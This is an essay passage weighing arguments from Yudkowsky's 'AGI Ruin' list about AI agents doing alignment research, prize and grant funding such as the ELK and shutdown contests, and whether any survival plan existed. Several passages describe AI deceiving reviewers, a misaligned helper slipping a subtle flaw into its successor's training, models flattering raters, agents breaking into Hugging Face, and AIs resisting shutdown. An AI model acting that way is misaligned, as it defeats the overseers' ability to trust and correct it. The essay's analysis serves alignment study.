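### Two papers that experts rejected

Kirgis and colleagues tested more open-ended research. They asked researchers who had written two unpublished papers for their main questions, then gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents six days and $3,000 in model usage, plus computing for experiments, to answer each one. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works with tables receives data unlike its training data.

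The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing systems and ran hundreds of experiments. The original authors found the agents' first ideas reasonable, but the agents dropped those ideas after small, weak tests. The agent working on tables ruled out six approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left, and then argued that the kind of method it wanted could not exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap". The original authors rejected both papers, giving the one on personas a 2 and the one on tables a 1 on a scale of 1 to 6.

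AI reviewers had already found many of the same faults. One that was given only the finished drafts never recommended accepting either paper, though it usually rated them weak rejections where the experts rated them clear rejections. It also listed the most serious faults among many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. The agents narrowed their claims and added caveats when they should have started again. When a more lenient reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, they gave that recommendation too much weight.

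The AI reviewer's criticisms fit Christiano's view that finding flaws is easier than producing good work. But both papers were bad, so nobody can tell whether the reviewer recognised poor quality or would have rejected any paper.

The human graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approaches. Two of the study's leaders are also known for their position on whether AI will soon improve itself explosively. They acknowledge this in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a summary for general readers, and would like people who disagree with them to help run future tests. But bias is unlikely to explain the verdicts, because the faults in the two papers were plain.

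### Whether this extends to conceptual work

These cases are evidence against the strongest version of item 38. Experts looked at confident, technically competent work and saw that it had achieved little, and one of the two rejected papers was on a subject close to alignment. Judging the papers took days, while the original research had taken months. But judging was faster partly because the authors had learned what to look for during those months.

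Much of that help is missing for conceptual alignment work. Epoch AI's researchers had a score, a human result to compare it with, and transcripts of what the models did. Nobody has yet solved the problem of aligning a superhuman AI, so there is no finished solution to compare new work with. The errors in Epoch AI's case were also familiar, such as small samples, lucky runs and borrowed ideas. A paper about how a future AI will reason could avoid all of these and still be worthless because of one mistaken assumption about that AI.

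The experts also saw only bad papers, so their rejections don't show whether they can recognise good work, including work that looks odd at first. The personas agent found that training a model on a misaligned style alone didn't make it misbehave more broadly. Kirgis and colleagues considered this potentially interesting, but the AI reviewer dismissed what appears to be the same finding as "close to definitional". A fairer test would mix strong and weak papers and hide their origin, but for conceptual alignment work the organisers would first have to know which papers were strong.

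The number of results to check is also a problem. Chen and colleagues say running an agent costs about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers, and that agents produce far more methods than people could inspect by rerunning them. Even if each result is easier to check than to produce, people will run out of time for checking once results cost almost nothing to produce. They could have AIs do more of the checking, but they would then need to know that those AIs were honest. Epoch AI caught the inflated scores partly because the models had written down what they were doing. Google's accident with Gemini shows that developers can't count on models to keep writing this down.

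## Whether money and outside talent can buy progress

In item 40 Yudkowsky argues that a rich funder could not fix the shortage of people who can check alignment research by hiring some of the world's best physicists and mathematicians to do the research, or at least to judge it. In item 38 he says that even a billion dollars would produce mostly noise, which would "drown out what little progress was being made elsewhere".

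### The case against hiring geniuses

Item 40 is about people with "nice legible accomplishments" in fields where it soon becomes clear whether a result is good. Yudkowsky's first objection is that they may do worse without that feedback. A programmer who runs her code fifty times a day can guess freely, because she finds out within seconds when a guess is wrong. If she guesses as freely on a problem where nothing corrects her for years, she may spend those years on a mistaken approach.

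He also faults them for picking a field where their talent would show, "even if that maybe wasn't the place where humanity most needed a genius". This is unfair to many of them, since a mathematician who is famous today probably chose her subject before she could have heard of alignment.

His last objection is that the skill is rare, so any given genius probably lacks it. That is true of almost any rare skill, but it doesn't settle whether to hire geniuses. Suppose one person in a million has the skill, but one in a hundred leading scientists does. Most leading scientists would lack it, but they would be ten thousand times as likely as the average person to have it. Hiring them could still make sense, as long as the funder could tell which few had it.

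Yudkowsky's claim is narrower than it first sounds. He makes a concession about able people in their twenties who are interested and have done their reading. He also writes, in item 43 of the copy of the list on MIRI's website, that in worlds that survive, half the people going into string theory went into alignment instead "and made real progress there". He evidently thinks people with a physicist's talent could do the work if they took it up early and for its own sake, but he doubts that a funder can get the same result by paying a large salary to someone with an established reputation.

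### Paying before the work or after it

He has more hope, though "not significant hope", for a funder who credibly promises large payments for good work that already exists (retrospective funding) and keeps this separate from bets on people who may do good work later (prospective funding).

Suppose ten teams each need $1 million to attempt a problem, and each has a one in ten chance of solving it. A funder who pays in advance spends $10 million and gets one solution on average. A funder who pays afterwards could promise $10 million for each solution. The expected cost is the same, but the teams now bear the risk of failure. A team that knows its chances are worse than one in ten will stay away, so the funder doesn't have to predict who will succeed. But a good team with no savings must find an investor or stay away too.

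All this assumes that the funder recognises a solution. Suppose instead that the funder always accepts a real solution but also accepts a failed one a third of the time. A team that makes an honest attempt then has a 40% chance of payment, made up of a 10% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of failing but being paid anyway. It can expect $4 million, or $3 million after costs. A team that spends only $100,000 on something that looks like a solution can expect about $3.3 million, or $3.2 million after costs, which is slightly more than the honest team makes.

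Funders need a competent judge whether they pay before or after the work is done, though finished work is easier to judge than proposals. Retrospective funding works best when a few years' delay shows which work was good. But if the decisive test of an alignment method is the first critical try, the funder has to decide before that test.

### The first prizes

One of the eight DeepMind researchers who rated the list in 2022 responded to item 40 by asking what people had tried. Contests up to then had involved far less than $5 million per person. *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize* describes a competition with four rounds and prizes of $10,000 to $20,000 a round. Entries fell from 40 in the first round to 10 in the last. The page cites a lack of prestige and the time the organisers had to put in, so larger prizes might not have helped much.

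The Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran a bigger contest in early 2022 on ELK, the problem of getting an AI to report honestly what it knows. *Prizes for ELK proposals* set an unusually definite standard for judging entries. Entrants had to propose a way to train an honest reporter, and the proposal had to survive every counterexample ARC had published. A proposal would earn $5,000 if the judges had to invent a new counterexample to defeat it. It could earn $50,000 if it was new to them and either seemed promising enough or took a new idea to defeat. ARC also funded some work retrospectively, giving $11,000 to four people for proposals they had already made.

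The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals. ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000, but did not award a $50,000 prize.

One prize-winning idea, from Sam Marks, started with a robber who raises a screen in front of the vault's camera. The screen shows a film of the diamond safely in place. If the screen goes up slowly, the camera records it, and anyone watching knows that something is wrong. Suppose the robber makes ten attempts, each with a faster screen, and the tenth screen goes up between two frames, so the camera misses it. The ninth and tenth robberies are almost identical, so an honest reporter describes them in almost the same way. A reporter that imitates human beliefs reports the theft nine times and then reports that the diamond is safe. Developers might therefore train against dishonesty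 by penalising a reporter whose answers change sharply when the predictor's calculations have barely changed.

The judges' counterexample was a predictor that stores its picture of the world as sentences. Adding "not" to a sentence barely changes the stored text but can reverse its meaning. An honest reporter's answers would then change sharply too, and the reporter would be penalized for being honest.

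The main families of proposals covered about 90% of the entries, and the judges had a similar answer to each family. Most entries explored approaches the judges had already considered, though some contained perspectives, tricks and counterexamples that were new to them. The judges had underestimated how far different people's ideas would converge.

That convergence counts against the hope that a prize would bring in many new ideas. It is more encouraging about people's ability, because many who read ARC's report could retrace a good part of its researchers' thinking within weeks. Some of them already worked on alignment, though, including the winners Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind and Abram Demski of MIRI.

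The judges could reject a proposal by describing a case where it failed, which anyone could then check. Ranking the remaining proposals was much harder. The Alignment Research Center admitted making many "fuzzy judgment calls" and applying slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and it warned that not winning a prize was not a consistent sign of a proposal's value.

### What $61,000 bought

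In late 2022 a group called AI Alignment Awards opened two contests aimed mainly at people who had never worked on alignment. One was on goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. The other was on the shutdown problem, the problem of designing an AI that lets people switch it off, doesn't try to cause or prevent this, and otherwise does its job well. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended a $75,000 grant for the shutdown contest. *Announcing AI Alignment Awards* offered up to $100,000 for exceptional work.

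An early version of the rules gave half the marks for explaining how a proposal dealt with a core problem, a quarter for understanding the problem and a quarter for describing the proposal's limitations. A judge could award full marks without knowing whether the proposal works.

Readers argued about who was fit to award the prizes. The senior judges were Soares, Wentworth, Ngo and Lauro Langosco, the lead author of the paper about the coin. One commenter skimmed their profiles and found only one first-author paper between them at a top machine learning conference. He thought highly of the judges, but expected other machine learning researchers to conclude that the alignment community couldn't find a single senior researcher in their field who took it seriously. The organisers answered that they had picked people who had thought hard about these two problems, and that nobody had yet defined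 the problems well enough for precise grading.

A researcher who had written several papers on corrigibility had a deeper objection. He considered the technical side of the problem mostly solved and thought a well-known paper by Soares and colleagues had started a myth that it was very hard. Soares was about to judge entries on that same problem. A different judge would count different entries as progress, and a larger prize would not settle who was right.

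*Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* lists seven main prizes from 118 entries, worth $61,000 in total. The largest was $16,000. Wentworth praised the top entry on goal misgeneralisation for its "unusually strong grasp" of one issue but didn't find the proposal particularly promising. Another winner was a study by Ethan Perez and colleagues that used language models to write tests for other language models. The researchers were already established and the prize was $6,000, so the contest probably didn't prompt the work.

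The shutdown contest produced the clearest results. The philosopher Elliott Thornley won the $16,000. He proved that the problem is hard even for AIs that meet weaker conditions than those in Soares's earlier paper, then examined which of the conditions a designer could drop. He suggested an AI with no preference between futures in which someone presses the shutdown button at different times. Soares called the entry "a great start".

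Maximilian Snyder won $11,000 for a proof that two reasonable-sounding rules conflict. The first rule is that if two actions carry the same chance of shutdown, the AI should prefer the one with the higher average score. The second is that if one action scores higher than another both when shutdown happens and when it doesn't, the AI should prefer it. This is meant to stop the AI from giving up any of its score to change the chance of shutdown. Four possible actions are enough to show the conflict:

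| Action | Chance of shutdown | Score if shut down | Score if not | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 9 | 0 | 8.1 |
| B | 90% | 1 | 10 | 1.9 |
| C | 10% | 0 | 9 | 8.1 |
| D | 10% | 10 | 1 | 1.9 |

The AI prefers A to B and C to D under the first rule, and B to C and D to A under the second. Together these preferences form a cycle, so any design for a safe off-switch has to break one of the two rules. Soares expected this to be useful for examining proposals, because one can ask which rule each design breaks and why.

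So a small contest bought at least two pieces of work that a leading pessimist thought worth having, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that money yields only noise. But both proofs are about idealised agents, and developers would still have to build a real one. Thornley proposed training his by putting it in the same situation many times and rewarding it for balancing its choices, but he called the method speculative.

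### Larger grants

OpenAI offered much more money through *Superalignment Fast Grants*, a $10 million programme with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Academic laboratories, nonprofits and individuals could apply for between $100,000 and $2 million, and graduate students could apply for $150,000 fellowships. Applicants needed no experience of alignment, and OpenAI promised a decision within four weeks of the deadline. It asked grantees to send a brief email every quarter and make their results public at the end. These terms kept paperwork light but left others to assess whether the programme brought aligned superhuman AI any closer.

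Several AI companies and philanthropists set up another fund of more than $10 million in late 2023. The fund chose its latest recipients from over 100 proposals, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

The British government's Alignment Project comes closest to the hiring of eminent outsiders that Yudkowsky had in mind. The UK AI Security Institute launched it in July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, companies and charities. By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries. Staff shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 received funding.

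Some of the recipients are the kind of people item 40 describes. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are leading economists who study how rules and information shape people's behaviour. They plan to apply the mathematics from that work to AI systems, including to what an AI should remember and what its designers should make it forget. Eva Silverstein, a string theorist at Stanford, is working with Surya Ganguli on a procedure for adjusting a neural network during training. With today's procedures, nobody can predict which of many possible solutions training will produce. With theirs, the solutions follow a known probability distribution, and they want to find out whether developers could use this to steer training towards aligned solutions.

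Silverstein and Ganguli's idea bears on a problem from Yudkowsky's list, because Yudkowsky argues in items 16 and 17 that nobody can choose which inner properties training produces. The idea may still fail, or work only for properties that developers can already measure. The UK AI Security Institute said it was optimistic about the field because of the scale and breadth of the applications. The 800 applications show that many capable people will work on alignment if they are paid, which was less obvious in 2022, but we can't tell from them how good the research will be.

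The grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, well below Yudkowsky's $5 million each. The UK AI Security Institute had planned a second round for summer 2026, but its *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely this year. Academics who might leave their own subject for alignment have reason to ask whether the money will last.

A nonprofit called Resolution received far more. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* (2026) describes a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on how well Resolution recruits and how much computing power it needs. The ELK prizes, by contrast, depended on research results. Resolution and its funder went from first conversation to final agreement in only six weeks. A funder that could tell good alignment work from bad might have tied some of the $52 million to results, though it may also have wanted to avoid rewarding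 whatever was easiest to finish.

Resolution's plan partly answers item 40. Yudkowsky wants people who can work without quick feedback, while Resolution wants to create more feedback by having its researchers use AI systems to help prove theorems about alignment. They think theory offers more ways to check an answer than experiments that push up a score. A mathematician could then keep the habits that made her successful. Someone would still have to decide whether the theorems describe real AI systems, which no proof can establish.

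### Scott Aaronson at OpenAI

In June 2022, the month the list was published, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson took leave from the University of Texas to work on AI safety at OpenAI. He was famous for his work on quantum computing, a field where proofs settle most arguments. He stayed for about two years, and his main project was a hidden watermark for text written by a language model.

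A language model gives each possible next word a probability, p, and picks one at random according to those probabilities. In Aaronson's scheme, a secret key and the preceding words generate a number r between 0 and 1 for each candidate, and the program picks the candidate with the largest value of r^(1/p). Suppose "cat" has a probability of 0.9 and an r of 0.5, while "dog" has a probability of 0.1 and an r of 0.8. The program writes "cat", because its value is about 0.46 and the value for "dog" is about 0.11. Over many choices, each word still appears about as often as its probability implies, so readers notice nothing. Someone with the key can recalculate r for each chosen word and see that the values are higher than chance would explain.

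The mathematics is elegant, and OpenAI built a working version but had not released it when he left in 2024. Anyone can remove the watermark by having another program reword the text.

Aaronson's case fits item 40 fairly well. He found a well-defined problem that suited his skills and solved much of it. But the watermark helps people catch students and propagandists who misuse a model, and does little about a model with goals of its own. Aaronson himself argued in a November 2022 lecture that researchers need either experiments or rigorous mathematics to make progress, and that alignment had until recently had neither. Yudkowsky would add that someone has to find the right problems before either exists. We can't tell from one man's two years what a hundred such people would do, and the company Aaronson worked for had its own uses for his time.

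### Physicists and the ILIAD conference

Wentworth is as gloomy about the field as Yudkowsky, but disagrees with him about outsiders. In *The Field of AI Alignment* he writes that physicists who come to understand the hard parts of alignment tend to see ways to start on them immediately, while most people see none. His example is the attendees at ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory. He thought most of them were at little risk of turning to easier problems, since they could see ways to attack the hard ones, and that many were already making progress.

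He attributes this to years of technical study. He has tried to train people who lack it and now thinks there is no substitute. He thinks doctorates in almost all other technical subjects, including machine learning, don't give the same general skill. He cares about the skill rather than the degree, and has only an undergraduate degree himself. He would also keep the newcomers largely apart from the existing field, so that they spend their time with people who value progress on the hard problems.

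If Wentworth is right, the ability Yudkowsky calls mysterious is partly an ordinary one that universities already teach, and a funder could look for it by reading CVs. But the people at ILIAD were hardly a random sample of physicists, since a physicist who saw no footholds would have had little reason to attend a conference on alignment theory. A foothold can also lead to no progress. Wentworth himself decides which problems are hard and whether someone has made progress on them, and an unfriendly reviewer of his essay pointed out that people at ILIAD were split over it. One of them complained that he made no effort to understand the work he criticised.

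The grants to Silverstein, Ganguli and others are a better test than the conference was, because the recipients had established careers outside alignment. If Wentworth is right, some of them will make progress on problems he considers hard, but if Yudkowsky is right, nearly all of them will do competent work on other problems.

### A billion dollars

The ELK prizes, OpenAI's grants, the AI Safety Fund, the Alignment Project and Resolution's grant total a little over $200 million, most of it for Resolution. Yudkowsky's billion may soon follow. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects wealth from AI to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. If a fortieth of that went to alignment, the field would receive $1 billion a year. Berger's forecast depended on Anthropic and OpenAI going public,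 which Anthropic has since done.

Weak research at that scale can do real damage even if it takes no money from good research. Able researchers have more trouble finding one another's work. Students are more likely to learn from someone with poor standards, and a funder who consults a random expert is more likely to get bad advice. Alignment has fewer ways than machine learning to correct such damage.

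The harm depends on how well people can judge research, and informed people disagree about even the largest lines of it. Braun (2026), in *Dan Braun's Shortform*, wished that the typical safety researcher were more ambitious and complained that jobs and funding discourage ambition. Buck Shlegeris, who leads the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, replied that he was glad about ARC's ambitious work but thought interpretability had probably been "pretty bad" for the field, because it used up people who could have done something else. Soares and Wentworth both consider interpretability one of the few promising directions. A donor could follow the advice of Shlegeris, Soares or Wentworth and still fund work that another serious expert would have stopped.

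Some funders are now trying to find better judges. Lightcone Commons, a funding platform from the organisation that runs LessWrong, lets donors defer to evaluators with strong track records and share the cost of a grant with others. That could spare Yudkowsky from having to supervise everyone's work. But an evaluator's track record depends on how well earlier grants turned out, and on the hardest problems someone has to decide what counts as a good result.

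Money has bought some clearly useful work. Coefficient Giving gave Redwood Research $36 million, and OpenAI brought Redwood in to help investigate when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. An investigation like this has a definite question and evidence to examine, so a funder can tell whether the investigators did it well.

The new money also ties funders to the industry that the field is supposed to scrutinise. Chen (2026) asked in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person he consulted guessed somewhat more than 10%. Many donors hold much of their wealth in AI, so a crash would shrink their grants. If the boom continues, they will have more to give, but also a financial reason to prefer researchers who think the companies can manage the danger.

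## What counts as a plan, and whether one existed in 2022

In item 42 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says the alignment field has no plan. He mentions his conditions for one in passing, in the text on MIRI's website. It must be written down, it can't be secret, it must be a plan "for how to survive", and it can't have "giant visible gaping holes" that he can point to at once. He also thinks a surviving world would have had one several decades earlier.

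Anyone can check whether a plan is written and public. Aiming at survival is a stricter condition than it looks, because a company could align its own AI perfectly and a competitor's AI might still kill everyone. Item 42 begins with the plans of whole worlds and ends with the plans of organisations, which could be only part of a plan for the world. The condition about holes depends on who is looking for them. It would be fairer to say that a plan fails if a critic can quickly describe how it would go badly wrong and its makers have no answer.

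MIRI's revised copy of the list, last updated in May 2025, leaves out item 42 but keeps the sentence "The worlds of humanity that survive have plans."

When Rob Bensinger announced MIRI's challenge in December 2022, he argued that a plan makes a project state its crucial assumptions in one place, where people can notice contradictions and change course as evidence arrives. The pessimists don't expect events to follow the plan. Bensinger accepted that a plan could have branches and that a company could keep the sensitive details vague.

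### Four things people call a plan

Much of the argument about item 42 comes from people using one word for different things.

| Kind of plan | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Research agenda | Learn to read the concepts inside a neural network | What to do if the research fails or takes too long |
| Conditional policy | If a model can help people make biological weapons, don't release it without strong safeguards | How to build the safeguards |
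| Design that would work on paper | A training method, with an argument that the resulting AI will be aligned | Whether the argument's assumptions are true |
| Commitment to adapt | Release slightly better models one at a time and fix problems as they appear | Problems that appear too late to fix |

Yudkowsky's condition about holes best fits a design on paper, where a critic can look for the step that fails. A research agenda hardly has holes in this sense, because it only commits people to looking for an answer. AI companies commonly commit to adapting. According to *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, their main safety story is that each model will differ only slightly from the last, so developers can keep improving their methods. Whether that works depends on how powerful a system they can build before those methods fail.

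### MIRI's own strategy

One document, published by MIRI in 2017, comes close to a plan for the whole world. Bensinger quoted it at length in the discussion under Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (2022). MIRI started from a good long-term future and repeatedly asked what would most likely lead to it.

Humanity would need time to work out what it wants, so someone would first have to end the period in which anyone might build a catastrophic AI. MIRI thought this would probably take new technology, which a limited AGI could help develop. The AGI should have only the abilities this job required, because each extra ability would make it harder to align. Its builders would need a lead over their competitors. They would also need to understand their system thoroughly, so researchers would have to steer the field early towards kinds of AI that people can understand.

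The strategy was written down, public and aimed at survival, but it had two large gaps. It required an "operationally adequate" project, meaning one run well enough to build AGI safely, and MIRI said in 2017 that no project met all the conditions for adequacy. It also required developers to know what problem each part of their AI was solving, but by 2022 the leading companies were building large neural networks that nobody understood in this way.

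Yudkowsky wrote *Six Dimensions* in 2017 as well, but MIRI released it only on 30 May 2022, six days before the list. MIRI's summary of what makes a project adequate includes:

- security good enough to keep others from stealing its work
- the ability to keep dangerous discoveries unpublished
- leaders whom people can trust with the result
- a commitment to the common good
- security mindset
- enough resources
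- a heavy priority on alignment

The project would also need a big enough lead to spend substantial time on safety. These conditions mostly concern the organisation, so even a company with a flawless design could fail them if it leaked its discoveries or rushed the work. A project could publish its strategy and keep dangerous technical results to itself, as Bensinger's allowance for blurred details suggests, so the conditions need not conflict with the demand for a public plan.

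By the end of 2022 MIRI no longer had an organisational plan for solving alignment. When a reader asked for it, Bensinger answered, "we don't currently have one". MIRI instead tried to make sure that any idea with "even a tiny scrap of hope" got money. Bensinger had said earlier that year that he wanted hundreds of people to try hundreds of approaches, so that much of the field could then move to whichever worked best. That is a commitment to adapt, and it would require someone to recognise the best approach. One reader defended MIRI by arguing that, because it wasn't building an AGI, it needed a plan less than the companies that were.

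In mid-2022, other groups mainly had research agendas. Christiano's group was working on eliciting latent knowledge. The DeepMind survey ended by listing possible work, including cooperation between developers, better monitoring of what models can do, and interpretability. Yudkowsky's impression was that neither DeepMind nor Anthropic had a plan, even a secret one. Soares guessed that individuals at both companies had plans, or pieces of them, that their employers hadn't agreed on. Bensinger admitted that MIRI hadn't checked with either company. Yudkowsky was probably right that no plan met all his conditions, but he overstated how little there was.

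### OpenAI's plan of August 2022

OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), by Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, was the most detailed company plan of that year. It proposed to build an AI that could help people solve the rest of the alignment problem. The plan appeared eleven weeks after Yudkowsky's list, but it wasn't a reply to him, since Leike had described the central idea on his blog in March.

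The plan starts with human feedback. People rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. OpenAI had used this method to produce InstructGPT, whose answers people preferred to those of an ordinary language model a hundred times larger. But people can't usefully rate work they can't judge, such as a huge program that may contain a hidden fault. A model might also learn to tell them what they want to hear.

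OpenAI therefore wanted to train AI systems to help people judge. In one experiment, a model criticized summaries, and people who read its criticisms found 50% more flaws. The criticisms helped even when somebody had written a summary to be plausible but wrong.

In the last stage, AI systems would do the alignment research and people would increasingly just review it. These systems would also help people align later systems. OpenAI thought a method that could align AI of any ability was probably very hard to find, so it planned to use AI to help look for one. It hoped the early helpers would be easier to align than an AGI, because they would need human-level skill only in the relevant subjects and could work without unrestricted internet access.

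This plan was written and public. It combined a research agenda with a commitment to adapt, and it covered only part of what survival requires. One reader pointed out that it left out what OpenAI would do with an aligned AGI, and how having one would stop somebody else from building an unaligned one. The reader called it a "meta-plan" because it was a plan for finding a way to align AI, not a description of one, and also noticed that OpenAI called interpretability important but gave it no role in any step. The reader compared this to a mathematical proof that never uses one of the theorem's assumptions.

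OpenAI concedes the plan's biggest hole in its own list of limitations, which is that even the weakest AI able to do useful alignment research may be too dangerous to use unless somebody has aligned it first. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that every plan had a visible hole, but counts against his remark that people lack an internal voice of caution.

### Whether developers can trust the helper

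Suppose OpenAI asks a misaligned AI assistant to design the training for the assistant's successor. The assistant could propose a method with a subtle flaw that passes on its own goals, and the reviewers might miss the flaw.

A commenter on *OpenAI's alignment plans*, a LessWrong discussion, suggested that the early helpers wouldn't have to be fully aligned, as long as they were too weak to do much damage. People could then use them to solve the remaining problems before building anything stronger. An OpenAI employee in the same discussion wasn't sure the approach would work in the worst case, and hoped the company would find a more robust plan.

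The suggestion works only if AI becomes useful for alignment research before it can deceive the people reviewing that research. Developers would then have a period in which they could get its help fairly safely. The DeepMind researchers listed which would come first as one of the questions behind their disagreements. The person who ran their survey later wrote that deception seemed to be lagging a bit behind usefulness, but that this could change.

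Developers would also have to use the period well, because a model that speeds up alignment research can speed up work on more powerful AI too. The reader who called OpenAI's approach a meta-plan asked how the company would hold back its next model until the alignment work on the current one was ready. OpenAI's plan needed a procedure for this, listed in the table above as a conditional policy, but didn't include one.

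OpenAI increased its commitment to the idea the next year. *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023) describes a new team that set out to build a trustworthy human-level alignment researcher and solve the problem in four years. Leike later moved to Anthropic, and in *Alignment is not solved* he writes that such a researcher is now in sight, though he still considers the alignment of superhuman AI unsolved. He also reports little progress on what he calls hard fuzzy tasks, whose answers nobody can reliably grade, but he thinks developers can measure enough other research for automation to be useful.

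One reader replied that even an honest helper could cause a problem. Human scientists work in separate groups, make different mistakes and correct one another. Many copies of one AI model could all make the same mistake and spread it through hundreds of small decisions about which results look interesting or what to put on a graph. Reviewers who check only the conclusions might not notice the mistake.

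### Whether survival requires a plan

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano agrees with item 42 that no plan at the time was particularly likely to work without a lot of iteration and modification. He thinks that if the problem turns out to be severe and arrives quickly, people would be much better off starting with something that could work on paper, though they would still have to adapt. But he doubts that surviving worlds have the kind of plan Yudkowsky wants, and he doesn't think Yudkowsky has an accurate picture of what successful plans look like.

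These views are consistent, because something can greatly improve the chance of survival without being necessary for it. Imagine 100 worlds, of which 10 have a good design on paper. Suppose 80% of those 10 survive and 40% of the other 90 do. The design doubles a world's chances, yet 36 of the 44 surviving worlds never had one. Now suppose only 1% of the worlds without a design survive. On average, about nine in ten survivors would have had one, as Yudkowsky expects. He and Christiano could therefore agree about how weak the plans of 2022 were and still disagree about item 42, because they disagree about how likely people are to survive without a good plan.

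Item 42 was among the four that the eight DeepMind researchers rejected most. In *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, they jointly explained that the kind of plan they thought Yudkowsky had in mind didn't seem necessary for survival. One respondent added that, depending on what "plan" means, either a plan already existed or many surviving worlds don't have one.

That is a good objection to the wording of item 42. If "plan" is meant loosely, Yudkowsky can plausibly say that every surviving world has one, but then OpenAI soon had one too. If it is meant strictly, he can say that nobody had one, but then he has to show that survival requires a plan of that kind. Another respondent was unsure about the item because they didn't know how hard it would be for the world to avoid building dangerous AGI. A world that never built it could survive without knowing how to align it.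 The survey's one-sentence summary of item 42 left out the complaint about holes, so the answers don't show whether the respondents thought any existing plan was sound.

### Apollo and the ozone layer

People have solved some large problems by planning carefully and others by adapting. In 1961 President Kennedy set the goal of landing a person on the Moon before the end of the decade. By the end of 1962 NASA had chosen its method, in which one spacecraft would orbit the Moon while a smaller one landed and returned to it. Two crews flew to the Moon and practised parts of the mission before Apollo 11 landed in July 1969. NASA still had to adapt after a fire during a ground test killed three astronauts in January 1967, and engineers redesigned much of the spacecraft.

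Governments protected the ozone layer with much less of a plan. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 at first required industrial countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. It also provided for regular reviews of the evidence. As evidence of damage grew and companies found substitutes, governments agreed in 1990 to end production by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996.

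The ozone case shows that the world can deal with a global danger without a complete solution on paper, as Christiano and the DeepMind researchers would expect. But the damage built up over years, scientists could measure it, and the ozone layer could recover once emissions fell. People wouldn't have those advantages on a first critical try. Apollo is somewhat closer to that situation, because the first crew to land depended on equipment that nobody had used on the Moon, though NASA could have tried again after a failed landing.

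*Are there lessons from high reliability engineering for AGI*, by an alignment researcher who used to work as a physicist at an engineering firm, offers a closer comparison than either. Some of his colleagues there built a sensor for the Parker Solar Probe, which flies through the Sun's outer atmosphere. They could test the sensor against heat and radiation on Earth, but it had to work the first time it reached the Sun. They succeeded partly because they knew exactly what it should measure, how accurately, and under what conditions.

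Nobody could write such a specification for an AGI that founds and runs a company. In 1994 even Jeff Bezos couldn't have specified how Amazon should run its cloud computing business, because that kind of business didn't exist yet. The physicist suggests that a specification would have to describe the AI's motives instead of its actions, and admits that he doesn't know how to write one. His example supports Yudkowsky's view that a first critical try calls for close planning. It also suggests that perhaps nobody in 2022 knew enough to write the required plan, however cautious they were.

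He doesn't think gradual progress removes the need for such planning. If physicists feared that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere, he argues, exploding one a tenth of the size and then one twice that size wouldn't help. The comparison is fair for failures that give no warning, but some AI failures have milder forms that people can study first.

Someone would still have to carry out a good design. The physicist cites *Six Dimensions* for his view that AI companies seem to lack the ability, culture and time for such rigorous engineering, and mostly don't want to do it.

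## Alignment plans published since 2022

Since 2022, AI companies have written far more about how they intend to avoid a catastrophe. In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which links safety measures to what its models can do. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from GovAI, counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. Written plans therefore now exist, but Yudkowsky asked for a plan for survival that a critic couldn't immediately fault. Most of the new documents only describe what a company will do when a model reaches a certain level of ability. Few explain how to align an AI more capable than its developers, or what would make a company stop building one.

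### OpenAI's four-year programme

OpenAI came closest to promising a solution with Superalignment, a four-year programme announced in July 2023 to build an AI that could do alignment research. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike. The company promised them a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. The team planned to find a way to train AI on tasks whose results people couldn't judge unaided, then deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods detected them. OpenAI admitted that it had no way to control a superintelligent AI.

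The programme lasted about ten months. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that OpenAI had never given the team anything close to the promised fifth. Before the breakup, the team had published some research, including the experiment with weak supervisors that Anthropic's agents later worked on, but nobody knows whether the plan would have succeeded with more time.

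MIRI's conditions for an adequate project, such as enough resources and a heavy priority on alignment, would have been a better guide to the problem that ended Superalignment than a search for technical flaws alone, which would have missed it.

### What Google DeepMind assumes

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, published in April 2025, is much more detailed. Its lead author is Rohin Shah, who told Soares in 2022 that he thought a sharp left turn was unlikely. Shah and his colleagues are mainly concerned with AI that performs as well as the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

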